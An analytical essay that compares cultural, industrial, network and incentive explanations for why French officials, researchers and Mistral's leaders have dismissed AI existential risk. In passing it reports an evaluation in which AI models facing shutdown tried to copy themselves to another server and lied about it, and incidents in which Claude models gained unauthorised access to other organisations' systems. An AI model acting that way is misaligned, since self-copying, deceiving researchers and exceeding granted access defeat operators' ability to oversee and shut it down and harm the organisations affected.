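# Why French elites have dismissed AI existential risk: cultural, industrial and institutional explanations compared

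## The question and how explanations can be compared

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. It became a political subject in 2023. In May of that year hundreds of researchers and company heads, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like work on pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. At a company event in Paris, he told the BBC that the idea of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Other prominent French researchers,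 company heads and officials expressed similar views, and by 2024 people who worked on AI governance were asking why the French government seemed so unworried.

In November 2023, however, France officially endorsed a warning about AI at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. With twenty-seven other countries and the European Union, it backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and of unintended problems of control. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the testing of such models, lists France, Meta and the Paris start-up Mistral AI among the participants. On 29 October, days before the summit, LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture,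 that is, of bending the rules to suit their own companies, in a post that DailyAI reproduced.

The contradiction is a little smaller than it looks, because the Bletchley text never uses the words "extinction" or "existential". Its signatories also left room for approaches that differ "based on national circumstances". A government could sign it and still regard the end of humanity as fiction. But the text does treat loss of control over AI as a serious concern, which LeCun would not.

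The two postures still coexisted in 2026. In October, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, questioned warnings about loss of control and said that AI remains software that its operators can disconnect (ABC Color, *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA*, 2026). A month later, Mistral was one of ten companies that signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety agreed at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The signatories committed to evaluating loss-of-control scenarios, and the developers among them also committed to building in ways to interrupt their models (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026).

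### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary by 2026.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. If an agent exceeds its instructions and an engineer shuts it down an hour later, that is not loss of control. Loss of control is one route to an existential catastrophe, but the two are distinct. A company could lose control of a system without causing an existential catastrophe, and people could deliberately cause one using a system that follows their instructions.

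Dismissal means publicly treating AI existential risk as unreal, as too remote to guide policy, or as something that people raise in bad faith. Mensch did the first and third in February 2026, when he called extreme risks "still science fiction" and the speeches about them deliberate diversions, in an interview that appeared in English as *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Someone who grants the risk, weighs it and puts other problems first is ranking it rather than dismissing it. For example, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that they take long-term risks seriously but that attention belongs on accountability. A government-appointed French commission is harder to classify. In 2024 it called existential risks hypothetical and listed other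 dangers that it thought should drive policy. A generous reader could call that a ranking too, but treating a risk as too hypothetical to guide policy counts as dismissal under this definition.

A national champion is a company that a government supports because it wants a domestic competitor in a strategic industry. Mistral is the French example. *Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says* (Ataman and Quest, 2025) notes that Macron regularly promotes the company and reports his fear that Europe will only consume AI that others develop.

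Effective altruism is a movement that began in Oxford and the United States and seeks the most effective ways of doing good. It has funded much of the work on AI existential risk, including courses, fellowships and organisations that bring newcomers into the field.

### Four explanations

According to the cultural explanation, French elites dismiss AI existential risk because they grew up with intellectual traditions that make the idea of a machine threatening humanity seem implausible or foreign, even before they consider any argument for it.

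According to the industrial explanation, French elites have dismissed existential risk because doing so serves the interests of French AI companies and of a state that wants independence from foreign suppliers. *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) gave an early version, in which French leaders suspect that rules against extreme risks will entrench the American companies that already dominate.

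The network explanation is that dismissal persists because few funded people and organisations in France argued for taking the risk seriously. A French policy worker who had been working with the government on AI governance proposed this in mid-2024, reasoning that other countries had similar sceptics but that barely anybody in France had presented the other side.

According to the incentive explanation, French elites dismiss AI existential risk because of the employers, funding and careers of French AI researchers. Researchers whose laboratory or start-up depends on rapid AI development have something to lose by sounding alarmed, and officials take advice from them.

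These accounts can all be true at once, so the useful question is how much each one adds. The network explanation, for example, concerns why a view lasts, so it is compatible with any account of how the view began.

### Four tests

In an invented case, doctors in a province called Norland publicly mock warnings about a painkiller. Someone suggests they do so because the manufacturer's factory is in Norland and employs thousands of their patients.

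**Is the cause present where dismissal is present?** Suppose doctors in Westland also mock the warnings, and Westland has no factory. Then mockery does not require a factory, although the factory may still have influenced the doctors in Norland. The same test can be applied to French education. According to DailyAI, LeCun and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain in the United States, both said in the same period that they suspected large technology companies of steering talk of AI risk to gain market dominance. Ng's example shows that people can reach this view without a French education, but a French education could still make the view more common.

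**Is the cause weaker where dismissal is weaker?** Eastland has a small packing factory, and its doctors grumble about the warnings without mocking them. Southland has no factory, and its doctors pass the warnings on to patients. This pattern supports the factory explanation, which would be much less plausible if Southland had the biggest factory in the country. France can be compared with other European countries and, because the French position has changed, with itself at different times. The comparison works only if the person rating the dismissal isn't influenced by the supposed cause, since anyone who already believes the factory explanation will hear grumbling as mockery.

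A cause must come before the attitude it is meant to explain, though something that came later may have helped sustain that attitude. LeCun's dismissal was public by 15 June 2023, when Taylor (2023) wrote about the split among business leaders and experts for *Fortune*. Mistral was founded that same year, so its commercial interests are unlikely to be the source of his opinion. The state's interest is older. Pouget traced Macron's promotion of openness in AI, which he connected with the wish for independence from American companies, back to at least 2018. The timing therefore counts against explaining LeCun's view by Mistral's interests, but not by the state's, and advocates of the industrial explanation need to specify which they mean.

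**Does the mechanism leave traces?** Causes of this kind work through people who hold meetings, accept money and copy each other's arguments, all of which can leave evidence. If Norland's doctors sat on the factory's advisory board, or repeated a sentence from its brochure including the misprint, that would be far better evidence of the factory's influence than the fact that they share a province. Political scientists call the search for such evidence process tracing.

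The same argument appearing in several places does not show that one party borrowed it from another. The charge that big companies use talk of risk to shut out competitors appears in LeCun's post of October 2023, in the French commission's report of March 2024 (as Pouget summarised it) and in Mensch's interview of October 2026. This order is consistent with the argument passing from researcher to state to company. It is equally consistent with all three reaching an obvious idea independently, and Ng's version makes that explanation more plausible. A distinctive shared phrase would be stronger evidence of borrowing, as would a recorded meeting after which an official changed position.

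Missing evidence counts against an explanation only where someone would have kept a record, as with public grants or registered lobbying. The network explanation attributes the dismissal to an absence of advocates, which would leave no such record. It can instead be tested by looking at what happened once some advocates did arrive. If officials who met them changed their minds, the earlier absence probably mattered.

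### Few countries and tangled causes

Very few of the twenty-eight countries at Bletchley help to separate the explanations. Testing the industrial one requires countries with a serious AI developer and similar countries without one, and Europe has almost none of the former. According to Realtid's *Macron ryter ifrån mot företagsledare*, a report of 30 November 2026 by the EU's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, credited the United States with 59 advanced models, China with 35, and Europe, including Britain, with two. With so few cases, a single stubborn minister or talkative founder can create or hide a national pattern. The comparison can therefore make an explanation more or less believable, but it can't measure the size of an effect.

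People ask about France because French dismissal is conspicuous, which also creates a selection problem. An investigator who studied only conspicuous cases would find many features they share, but couldn't tell whether countries where little dismissal was noticed share them too. Those countries therefore matter as much to the comparison as France does.

Several causes can also act on the same person. LeCun trained in France, which fits the cultural explanation. But in 2023 he worked for Meta, which released its models openly and stood to lose from limits on open release, and this fits the incentive explanation. Mensch is French and also runs Mistral, the national champion. Neither case separates the effect of culture from that of incentives. People exposed to only one of these influences are more informative, such as French academics with no company ties or foreign researchers employed by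 a French company.

The main difficulty is that the causes produce one another. If the factory in Norland also paid for the medical school where the doctors learned to distrust drug warnings, it would be hard to say whether their scepticism was a local tradition or a commercial product. Something similar may be true of France. Tsimpoukis, in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, studied the French press and social media from 2012 to 2022 and found that digital companies and the government had influenced how AI was presented, although other voices were present too. Part of what looks like a French way of thinking about AI in 2023 could therefore be the result of a decade of industrial and official messaging. Culture can also shape industrial policy. Pouget placed Macron's wish for a European "third way" in a Gaullist tradition of independence from the great powers,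 which gives the industrial explanation a cultural origin. Funders may also avoid a country whose officials ridicule their subject, in which case the lack of advocates is partly a result of the dismissal it is supposed to explain.

### The possibility that sceptics judged the arguments

All four explanations pass over something simpler. Perhaps the sceptics heard the arguments, thought about them and found them weak.

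It is plausible that some French elites considered the arguments for existential risk and rejected them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) mentioned numerous debates on the subject, many of them with his friend LeCun, so LeCun almost certainly knew the arguments. Bengio also told Business Insider that LeCun accepted that AI might reach human-level capability within a few years to a few decades. They disagreed about what would follow, and LeCun argued that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. The French neuroscientist Romain Brette also dismissed the risk, but for a different reason. In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, he argued that companies are already powerful human-made entities with goals at odds with human values, and that the reasonable worry is that AI will strengthen them. He called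 the evil-AI story a distraction.

If sceptics dismissed AI existential risk only on the merits of the arguments, they would address the stronger versions of the case, give the same reasons regardless of who employed them, and change their views when new evidence bore on those reasons. Mensch's claim that operators can always disconnect an AI system is a good test of the last prediction, because incidents can count for or against it.

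Researchers in Paris, London and Montreal can read the same papers, so if the merits of the arguments alone settled opinion, it would not differ much between countries. Anyone who thinks it does differ still has to explain why. The merits account best explains the views of individuals with a record of arguing about the issue, LeCun above all, and is weakest for people who only repeated the conclusion.

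Finding out why people hold a belief about AI also doesn't settle whether AI could destroy humanity. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Even if the factory paid Norland's doctors to mock the warnings, the painkiller might still be harmless, and only trials of the drug could show whether it was. The same applies to explanations of why people worry about AI. Mensch and LeCun attributed American warnings to the commercial interests of the companies that issued them, and they could be right about the motive even if the danger was real. Effective altruist money may explain why many people in Oxford and San Francisco came to worry, but that doesn't show their worry is unfounded.

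The causes of an expert's opinion still matter to outsiders, because most people cannot check the arguments themselves and rely on experts. If a researcher would have dismissed the risk whatever the evidence, because of salary or schooling, the dismissal gives an outsider almost no information about the risk. Learning this removes a reason for reassurance but adds no reason for alarm, and it doesn't change how good the researcher's arguments are.

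## What French officials, companies and researchers have said

The French statements cited as dismissals of AI existential risk deny different things, so a cause that explains one may not explain another. They take four forms, and several speakers have used more than one.

### Four forms of dismissal

Some speakers treat the danger as fiction, or as too remote to matter. In an interview in early February 2025, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, said the British had held the Bletchley summit at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, and "there was a bit of a science fiction moment". This is a claim about probability and timing, so evidence about what AI systems do should be able to strengthen or weaken it.

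Others say that different risks matter more. On 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde and France Inter that the real danger was AI's enormous influence on how people think and vote, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026). Ranking that danger first does not by itself dismiss the extreme risks, but in the same interview he called them science fiction.

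On 10 June 2026 Mensch accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing, repeating the charge of a commercial motive that LeCun had made in 2023. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation simply to stop others from catching up (franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026)). The charge gives listeners a reason not to look into the danger at all.

The last form of dismissal is that AI systems are software that people can switch off. When AFP asked Mensch on 28 May 2026 whether an out-of-control AI might endanger humanity, he replied that this made "strictly no sense", because developers always deploy models where someone can unplug them (Boursorama's *IA et défense* (2026)). This is a claim about the machines, unlike the charge about motives. Someone can also make it while believing that AI will become extremely powerful, which a person who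 dismisses the risk as "fiction" may not believe.

### The AI Commission's report of March 2024

The government's AI Commission, which Bouverot co-chaired with the economist Philippe Aghion, consulted 7,000 people and held hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of its report, *AI* (2024), concerns growth, jobs, training and computing power. The main passage on existential risk is in a chapter titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", which asks whether we should be afraid of AI. The Commission answered no, though it called for vigilance, and wrote that "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity".

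The Commission argued partly from history. People once wrongly feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, but railways did cause serious accidents, and public authorities had to respond. The Commission concluded that AI also calls for a response, in proportion to the risk and without giving up the benefits. This approach is sensible for technologies whose accidents a society can survive and learn from. But people who warn of extinction deny that advanced AI is such a technology, so the comparison with trains assumes the point in dispute.

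The rest of the Commission's argument was about capability. It wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, "let alone" threaten humanity as a whole, and that such prospects were hypothetical and might never materialise. Citing a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, it added that generative AI did not appear to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. These arguments concerned the systems of early 2024, whereas the warnings were mainly about later systems.

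In a later section, the Commission asked whether to prepare for an AI smarter than us and answered yes. It expected machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, gradually and on an uncertain timetable, and thought AI would probably be assisting people in every task by the end of the decade. It also sketched a dystopian future in which AI weakens democracy by influencing opinion, many workers find themselves out of place, and a few players hold the most advanced technology, but this future did not include humans losing control of an AI system. Much of the Commission's reassurance rests on the change being gradual, and it gave little argument for that beyond the slow progress of robots and self-driving cars. Even if the change is gradual, humans could still lose control.

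The Commission's recommendations were more cautious than its tone. It wrote that these hypothetical prospects could not be "the alpha and omega" of France's approach, but concluded that the country needed the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems. It proposed a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Its chart of the risks of generative AI includes "critical emergent behavior". The Commission's dismissal was relatively mild, since it let a danger it thought remote influence one recommendation.

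Critics replied in *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, whose English summary is a draft with blanks for the numbers of supporting experts and organisations. They correctly accused the Commission of confusing two open letters. The Commission's text describes the one-sentence statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, but its footnote cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023. Only the latter asks laboratories to stop work for a time. The Commission also gave the number of signatories as 60, while the critics counted hundreds of leading experts.

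The wrong footnote suggests that the drafters had not looked closely at the document they were answering, though it does not affect the Commission's reasons. It is only slight evidence against the idea that they studied the case for existential risk and found it weak, because a single assistant could have made the mistake.

More broadly, the critics complained that the Commission had dismissed many researchers' warnings without justification, left out the whole field of AI safety, and judged risks by past capabilities as though progress were about to stop. This last charge is unfair to the section on machines overtaking humans. It is fairer to the treatment of cybersecurity, where the Commission found no sign that AI would permanently favour criminals if defenders adopted it too. The critics noted that AI already outperformed 88% of human hackers in certain competitions. They blamed most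 of these failings on the Commission's membership.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

Bouverot was still co-chairing the Commission when one of Macron's aides asked her to prepare the summit France would host on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French renamed it the AI Action Summit, and "action" meant adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Safety, the focus at Bletchley, was one of five themes in Paris, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Bouverot said the organisers did not want to spend their time "talking only about the risks" (The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* (2025)).

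The agenda did not mention loss of control. Bouverot explained that there was "no evidence of that risk today" and that she wanted to rely on the existing scientific consensus. Two months earlier, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had told leading models in a fictional scenario that they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to a new server, and some lied when the researchers asked why. The attempts failed and the scenario was invented, so nobody had shown that a system could escape, but the test did provide some evidence of the risk, contrary to Bouverot's statement. As for scientific consensus, the International AI Safety Report had come out in January with the backing of 30 countries. Bengio, who led it, acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, but thought that nobody could dismiss it as science fiction any longer.

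Two commentaries from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, describe the Paris AI summit. Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul, nine months earlier, to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris (RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*). Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of those frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room, and the opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction (RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*).

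The second of these commentaries also found notably muted discussion of current harms. Much of the attention seems to have gone to economic opportunity instead, including the €109 billion of private investment in French AI that Macron announced. This suggests that the organisers were not merely ranking present dangers above speculative ones.

RUSI's commentators wanted more attention to safety. McDermid (2025), in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, recalled that safety came up in many forms during five days of events, including a gathering at the Institut Polytechnique. Van de Blankevoort (2025), in *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*, summarised a roundtable on evaluating AI that Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, held at a law firm on the summit's second day. These accounts fit RUSI's fairly well, since both events took place away from the main hall.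 Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, was confident that the right conversations were happening, while Bengio said that the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

People outside France used the slogan too. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, said after the summit that governments should "lead with science, not science fiction", as she had already done in the Financial Times (Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*). Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had attended the Bletchley summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Academics in several countries were tired of the subject by then, and in France the organisers of an international summit took the same view.

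Bouverot's doubts may come partly from experience. She earned a doctorate in AI in the early 1990s, then left the field because she did not expect it to affect society soon. She has since pointed out, according to The American Bazaar, that people have been claiming since the 1950s that machines would rival human intelligence. Watching such promises fail would give her a reason for scepticism unrelated to Mistral, although in December 2024 she joked about how wrong her own forecast had been. She does worry about AI, and warned in Context's *Q&A* that it could rapidly worsen the harm social media does to children.

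### Mistral's leaders in 2026

In April 2024 Mensch was also sceptical of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the full range of human intellectual abilities. He compared pursuing AGI to wanting to create God and said he believed in neither, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scetticismo e dubbi sull'IAG per il CEO di Mistral* (2024), which drew on his New York Times interview.

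By early 2026 he was talking mostly about power over information. On 14 January he told an audience at the École polytechnique that if two entities owned the portals through which people get information, they would have a power over thought that democracy could not survive (InformatiqueNews' *IA et souveraineté numérique, qui contrôle vos décisions ?*). In New Delhi five weeks later, he said the tools capable of such influence were in the hands of the very people who talked about existential risk. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported that he had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in mind. Amodei had recently published a 19,000-word essay on AI's dangers.

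In late May Mistral announced that it was working on AGI. That same week Guillaume Lample, its co-founder and chief scientist, said that general AI or superintelligence would probably appear very soon, so Europe had to have access to it (tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*). He thought it might lead to a cure for cancer. Mensch responded to Pope Leo XIV's call for the "disarming" of AI by saying that Europe needed its own capabilities as long as its adversaries threatened it and used AI (Clubic's *Le patron de Mistral répond au pape sur la guerre de l'Europe*).

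Mistral's leaders dismissed the extreme risks as science fiction in February and said in May that superintelligence was nearly here. These positions are compatible, because a person can expect superintelligence and still think that humans will stay in charge of it. Mistral's leaders evidently no longer regard superintelligence itself as fiction, only the idea that it would disobey. Their conclusion now depends heavily on the claim about unplugging, since doubt about AGI can no longer support it. Mensch also told AFP in May that Mistral builds in barriers to keep a model from taking "unreasonable actions".

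AI systems run on physical machines, and operators do shut them down. For that to be enough, an operator has to notice the problem in time, be willing to shut the system down, and be able to reach every running copy. Mensch's own product makes two of these conditions harder to meet. He said that Mistral Large 4, which the company launched in October 2026, could work for hours and carry out tasks autonomously. Mistral also planned to publish the model's weights, the internal settings it acquires in training, so that anyone could run it on their own hardware (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*). Mistral would then be unable to shut down every copy, though each user could still shut down their own.

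Incidents in the summer of 2026 challenged the claim. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during evaluations. When asked in late September about the safety debate, Mensch said it had served as cover for "the negligence of some of our competitors" (*Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*). He conceded that systems with many tools are very dynamic and can do things their users don't expect. He proposed better containment and monitoring, which Mistral sells, and saw no reason to slow down. ABC Color reported that on 8 October he again attributed the incidents to poor design and supervision rather than to any ability of the systems to act independently of their developers.

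Mensch may be right about the incidents, since an agent that someone can still shut down is not out of control. But his reply would fit almost any incident. If every escape is taken as proof that a company was careless, no escape can count as evidence that containment is difficult or that his claim about unplugging is wrong. He has not said what kind of incident would change his mind.

Between February and October he came to accept that AI agents misbehave, but he still dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity. In the same October interview he said of that idea, "ça ne veut rien dire" (roughly, "it's meaningless"). He said the main risk was that two or three companies would export a technology responsible for most of the world's growth. He argued that those companies had spent so much on their models that they had an interest in calling AI too dangerous for anyone else to deploy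 (Journal du Net).

### LeCun's technical argument

LeCun's case is older and more technical. He argues that today's AI systems lack what he calls world models, internal representations of how the world works that would let a system predict the effects of its actions. Without them, he says, a system cannot really reason, so people should see current AI as amplifying human intelligence rather than replacing it. In February 2026 he thought that AGI might not appear in his lifetime (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ). He was 65, so this is compatible with Bengio's earlier report that LeCun thought human-level AI was possible within a few decades.

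If this argument is correct, the systems now on sale are not on their way to taking over. But it doesn't rule out a takeover by a later system that does have world models. For that case, LeCun relies on his separate claim that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. An opponent could accept everything he says about current systems and still want to prepare for their successors.

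LeCun and Lample also disagree about when general AI will arrive. LeCun thinks it may be a lifetime away, while Lample expects it very soon. Lample's forecast, if correct, would remove LeCun's main reason for calm about the near future. If LeCun is right, Mistral's leaders are reassuring people about a machine that nobody knows how to build. The leading French sceptics therefore share a conclusion and a suspicion that warnings help the largest companies, but no single argument persuaded them all.

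LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after twelve years in charge of its AI research, to found his own start-up. He has remained sceptical of existential risk and concerned about concentrated control of AI. Before leaving, he argued that it would be catastrophic for the world's intellectual diversity if the most powerful models were controlled by a few hands, and he proposed sharing their weights to prevent this (InformatiqueNews).

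### How far the view extends

Parliament has been less dismissive than Mensch, though it has used some of the same vocabulary. OPECST, the science office shared by its two chambers, wrote in its summary of a November 2024 report that AI feeds "irrational anxieties" as much as excessive expectations. One deputy and two senators wrote the full report, *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024). At an earlier OPECST hearing, a speaker hoped that public education would prevent "fantasmes" about AI, and his first example was the fear of unemployment (Assemblée nationale). French politicians who complain of irrational fears about AI may therefore not be referring to extinction. The opening remarks at another hearing, in the 2025–26 session, mentioned jobs, the environment and copyright but not existential risk, though this omission does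 not amount to a denial (Assemblée nationale).

In June 2026 the American government, citing a security risk, demanded that Anthropic deny foreigners access to its most capable models, and the company withdrew them altogether. Garel, in *Guerre de l'IA, guerre de la hype*, described French politicians reacting in rare unison, with talk of an "AI war". Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, predicted that without massive investment French children would end up serving coffee to Americans or tea to the Chinese. The reaction Garel described was about France losing access to the models, and hardly about the security risk. Garel, who has no AI company to protect, thought that the AI industry's talk of threats to humanity's survival was largely marketing, but also that governments might have done well to hold back risky models sooner.

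Dissent among researchers is harder to measure. Critics of the AI Commission accused it of ignoring most AI safety specialists, but their draft contains blanks, so it is unclear how many experts in France they spoke for. The sceptics also disagree with one another, since Mensch runs an AI company and Brette fears what companies will do with the technology.

The French public did not clearly share the elite's lack of concern. In a 2023 survey that the French Artificial Intelligence Commission cited, 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development, compared with 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese. People can, however, want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction.

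The dismissal to be explained is therefore narrower than a national attitude. LeCun has dismissed the risk since 2023, both on technical grounds and by questioning motives. The AI Commission called it remote in March 2024 but asked for vigilance. The organisers of the Paris summit went further in February 2025, treating it as fiction and leaving loss of control off the agenda. Mensch used all four forms of dismissal in 2026, when he had more at stake commercially than any of the others. Dismissal was strongest among the people who advised on French AI policy, represented it abroad or ran France's leading AI company, but they based it on conflicting premises.

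## French intellectual traditions as an explanation

Stated loosely, as "the French are Cartesians", the cultural explanation fits almost anything a French person might say about AI. To be testable it needs four premises:

1. France has intellectual traditions hostile to the idea that a machine could threaten humanity.
2. The people who dismiss AI existential risk carry those traditions.
3. The traditions shape what those people say about AI.
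4. Elites in countries without the traditions dismiss the risk less.

The second premise is so easy to satisfy that it explains little. Pupils in general French lycées take a compulsory year of philosophy, so nearly every French official and researcher has encountered Descartes's work, including those who worry about AI. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the third and fourth premises.

### Four traditions and their links to AI

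René Descartes argued in the *Discourse on Method* (1637) that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, and he took this as a sign that machines lack reason. Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology, called the robot a myth in 1958. He wrote that people treat machines as mere assemblies of matter but also imagine that they have hostile intentions. Thinkers in a secular tradition see prophecies of the end of the world as religion in disguise, and the essayist Pascal Bruckner made this criticism of environmentalists in 2011. Another tradition criticises Silicon Valley as the source of an ideology. The writer Éric Sadin accused that ideology in 2016 of colonising the world.

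Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who chaired the ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS, applied the last two to AI well before the quarrels of 2023. His 2017 book *Le Mythe de la Singularité* examines the singularity, the supposed moment when machines outstrip humans and technical progress escapes their control. Ganascia found no scientific basis for it, likened belief in it to ancient Gnostic religion, and suspected the large technology companies of promoting it for their own purposes. The book appeared six years before Mistral was founded, so at least one French version of the dismissal did not depend on that company's existence.

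The other two links are weaker. *Technical imagining* (Kerruish, 2025) lists Simondon among its keywords and attacks the "myth" that generative machine learning is analogous to the human mind. But Kerruish works at an Australian university, and a person can reject that analogy and still fear what the machines will do. The link from Descartes to French AI policy is more a remark about national character than a developed argument. Pouget traced the French government's position to a political tradition, Gaullist independence, and named no philosopher.

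The list is also selective. In 1748 Julien Offray de La Mettrie answered Descartes with *L'Homme machine*, which held that human beings are machines. Another French tradition treats technology almost mystically and can be read as giving machines a will of their own. In *Q&A with Madeleine Chalmers* (2026), an interview about her book on French technological thought, Edinburgh University Press says she traces the "nonhuman turn", a movement in the humanities that grants agency to things other than people, to the avant-gardes and mysticisms of nineteenth-century France.

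Even Descartes offers less support for dismissing AI risk than his reputation suggests. His argument depended on the claim that no machine could hold a conversation about any subject that came up. Chatbots now come close enough to doing this that a consistent Cartesian has had reason to worry more since 2022.

### What the sceptics' own texts contain

If the traditions shape what French sceptics say, their texts should contain arguments that someone without a French education would be unlikely to make.

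LeCun's arguments show little sign of French intellectual traditions. His claim that current systems lack world models is about engineering. His other argument, that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, does sound a little like Simondon. But when he and the American neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in *Scientific American* in 2019, they based it on evolution, which does not require Simondon's ideas. They argued that animals acquired a drive to dominate because they had to survive and compete, whereas AI never went through natural selection.

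The AI Commission argued from the example of early railways and from what AI systems could do in 2024. Its phrase "dedemonizing AI" uses an ordinary French political term, *dédiaboliser*, which sounds religious but is best known from the far right's efforts to look respectable.

Mensch fits the secular explanation better, since he said in April 2024 that he believed in neither God nor AGI. But two years later his company, Mistral, announced that it was working on AGI. If his doubt had come from atheism, it should have lasted as long as he remained an atheist. It seems more likely that he made the comparison with God because it was memorable and suited Mistral's position at the time.

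The best text for this test is OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), the minutes of the November 2024 meeting at which the parliamentary office examined its report on AI. Senator Patrick Chaize began with the report's opening quotation, in which the Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos says that progress is no longer in man but in technology. He answered it with Marie Curie's line that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood, siding with a rationalist over an alarmist, though both are revered in France. The minutes give the title of Bernanos's book as *La France et les robots*, but it is actually *La France contre les robots* ("France Against the Robots"), a furious attack on machine civilisation.

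Speakers at the same meeting also showed a preference for deduction. Chaize described neural networks as "super statistics". Senator Corinne Narassiguin worried that machine learning, which generalises from examples, would make people forget the deductive reasoning on which most scientific knowledge rests. The deputy Alexandre Sabatou adapted Rabelais to conclude that AI without logic is only an illusion of intelligence. This preference is recognisably Cartesian, and it could plausibly lower a legislator's estimate of what such systems will ever do. However, American researchers who favour logic-based AI have made similar complaints for decades.

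When Narassiguin reached existential risk, however, she started with technical arguments. She called AGI an uncertain and distant hypothesis with a fragile scientific basis, giving the example of scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers add data and computing power. She also cited LeCun's view that current AI has no common sense. She then made a more cultural argument, that people who fear existential risk often favour transhumanist remedies, such as Elon Musk's idea of merging humans with machines, and that this vision rests on "une sorte de négation de la nature humaine" (a kind of denial of human nature). Later in the meeting she accused Musk of duplicity for calling for a moratorium while investing heavily to catch up with his rivals.

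The passage on transhumanism is the clearest sign of an intellectual tradition in any of these texts. It is a weak argument about the risk, because Hinton and Bengio fear the risk without proposing that anyone merge with a machine. By associating the worry with transhumanism, the passage makes it look like part of a foreign creed.

Other members drew on much the same humanism and became more anxious. Senator Daniel Salmon asked where man was in all this, and feared that human diversity would give way to one uniform way of thinking. The deputy Joël Bruneau raised the worry about loss of control when he asked whether AI was really a tool. Humans had always kept control of their tools, he said, but AI might end up commanding itself. In reply, Chaize took up Bruneau's other question, about electricity.

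So the third premise holds for parts of the parliamentary text, perhaps for one remark of Mensch's, and hardly at all for LeCun, the most influential of the sceptics. A defender could reply that culture makes some arguments feel convincing to people who then express them in technical language. That may be true, but then the explanation can no longer be tested by looking for traces in the texts and depends on comparison with other countries.

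### The catastrophist tradition

France has also produced some of the most thorough pessimism about technology anywhere. Jacques Ellul, a sociologist and lay theologian, published *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* in 1954. By *technique* he meant all the methods, in every field, that people adopt because they are the most efficient. He argued that this set of methods grows by its own logic. Each method creates problems that call for further methods, and anyone who declines the efficient option loses out to those who take it. People end up adapting to the system and can no longer steer it.

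Ellul's account does not involve machines disobeying people, so it offers little support for stories of a rebellious superintelligence. It does undermine Mensch's assurance that operators can always unplug an AI. On Ellul's view, they would still be physically able to do so, but a society organised around efficiency would have made it unthinkable.

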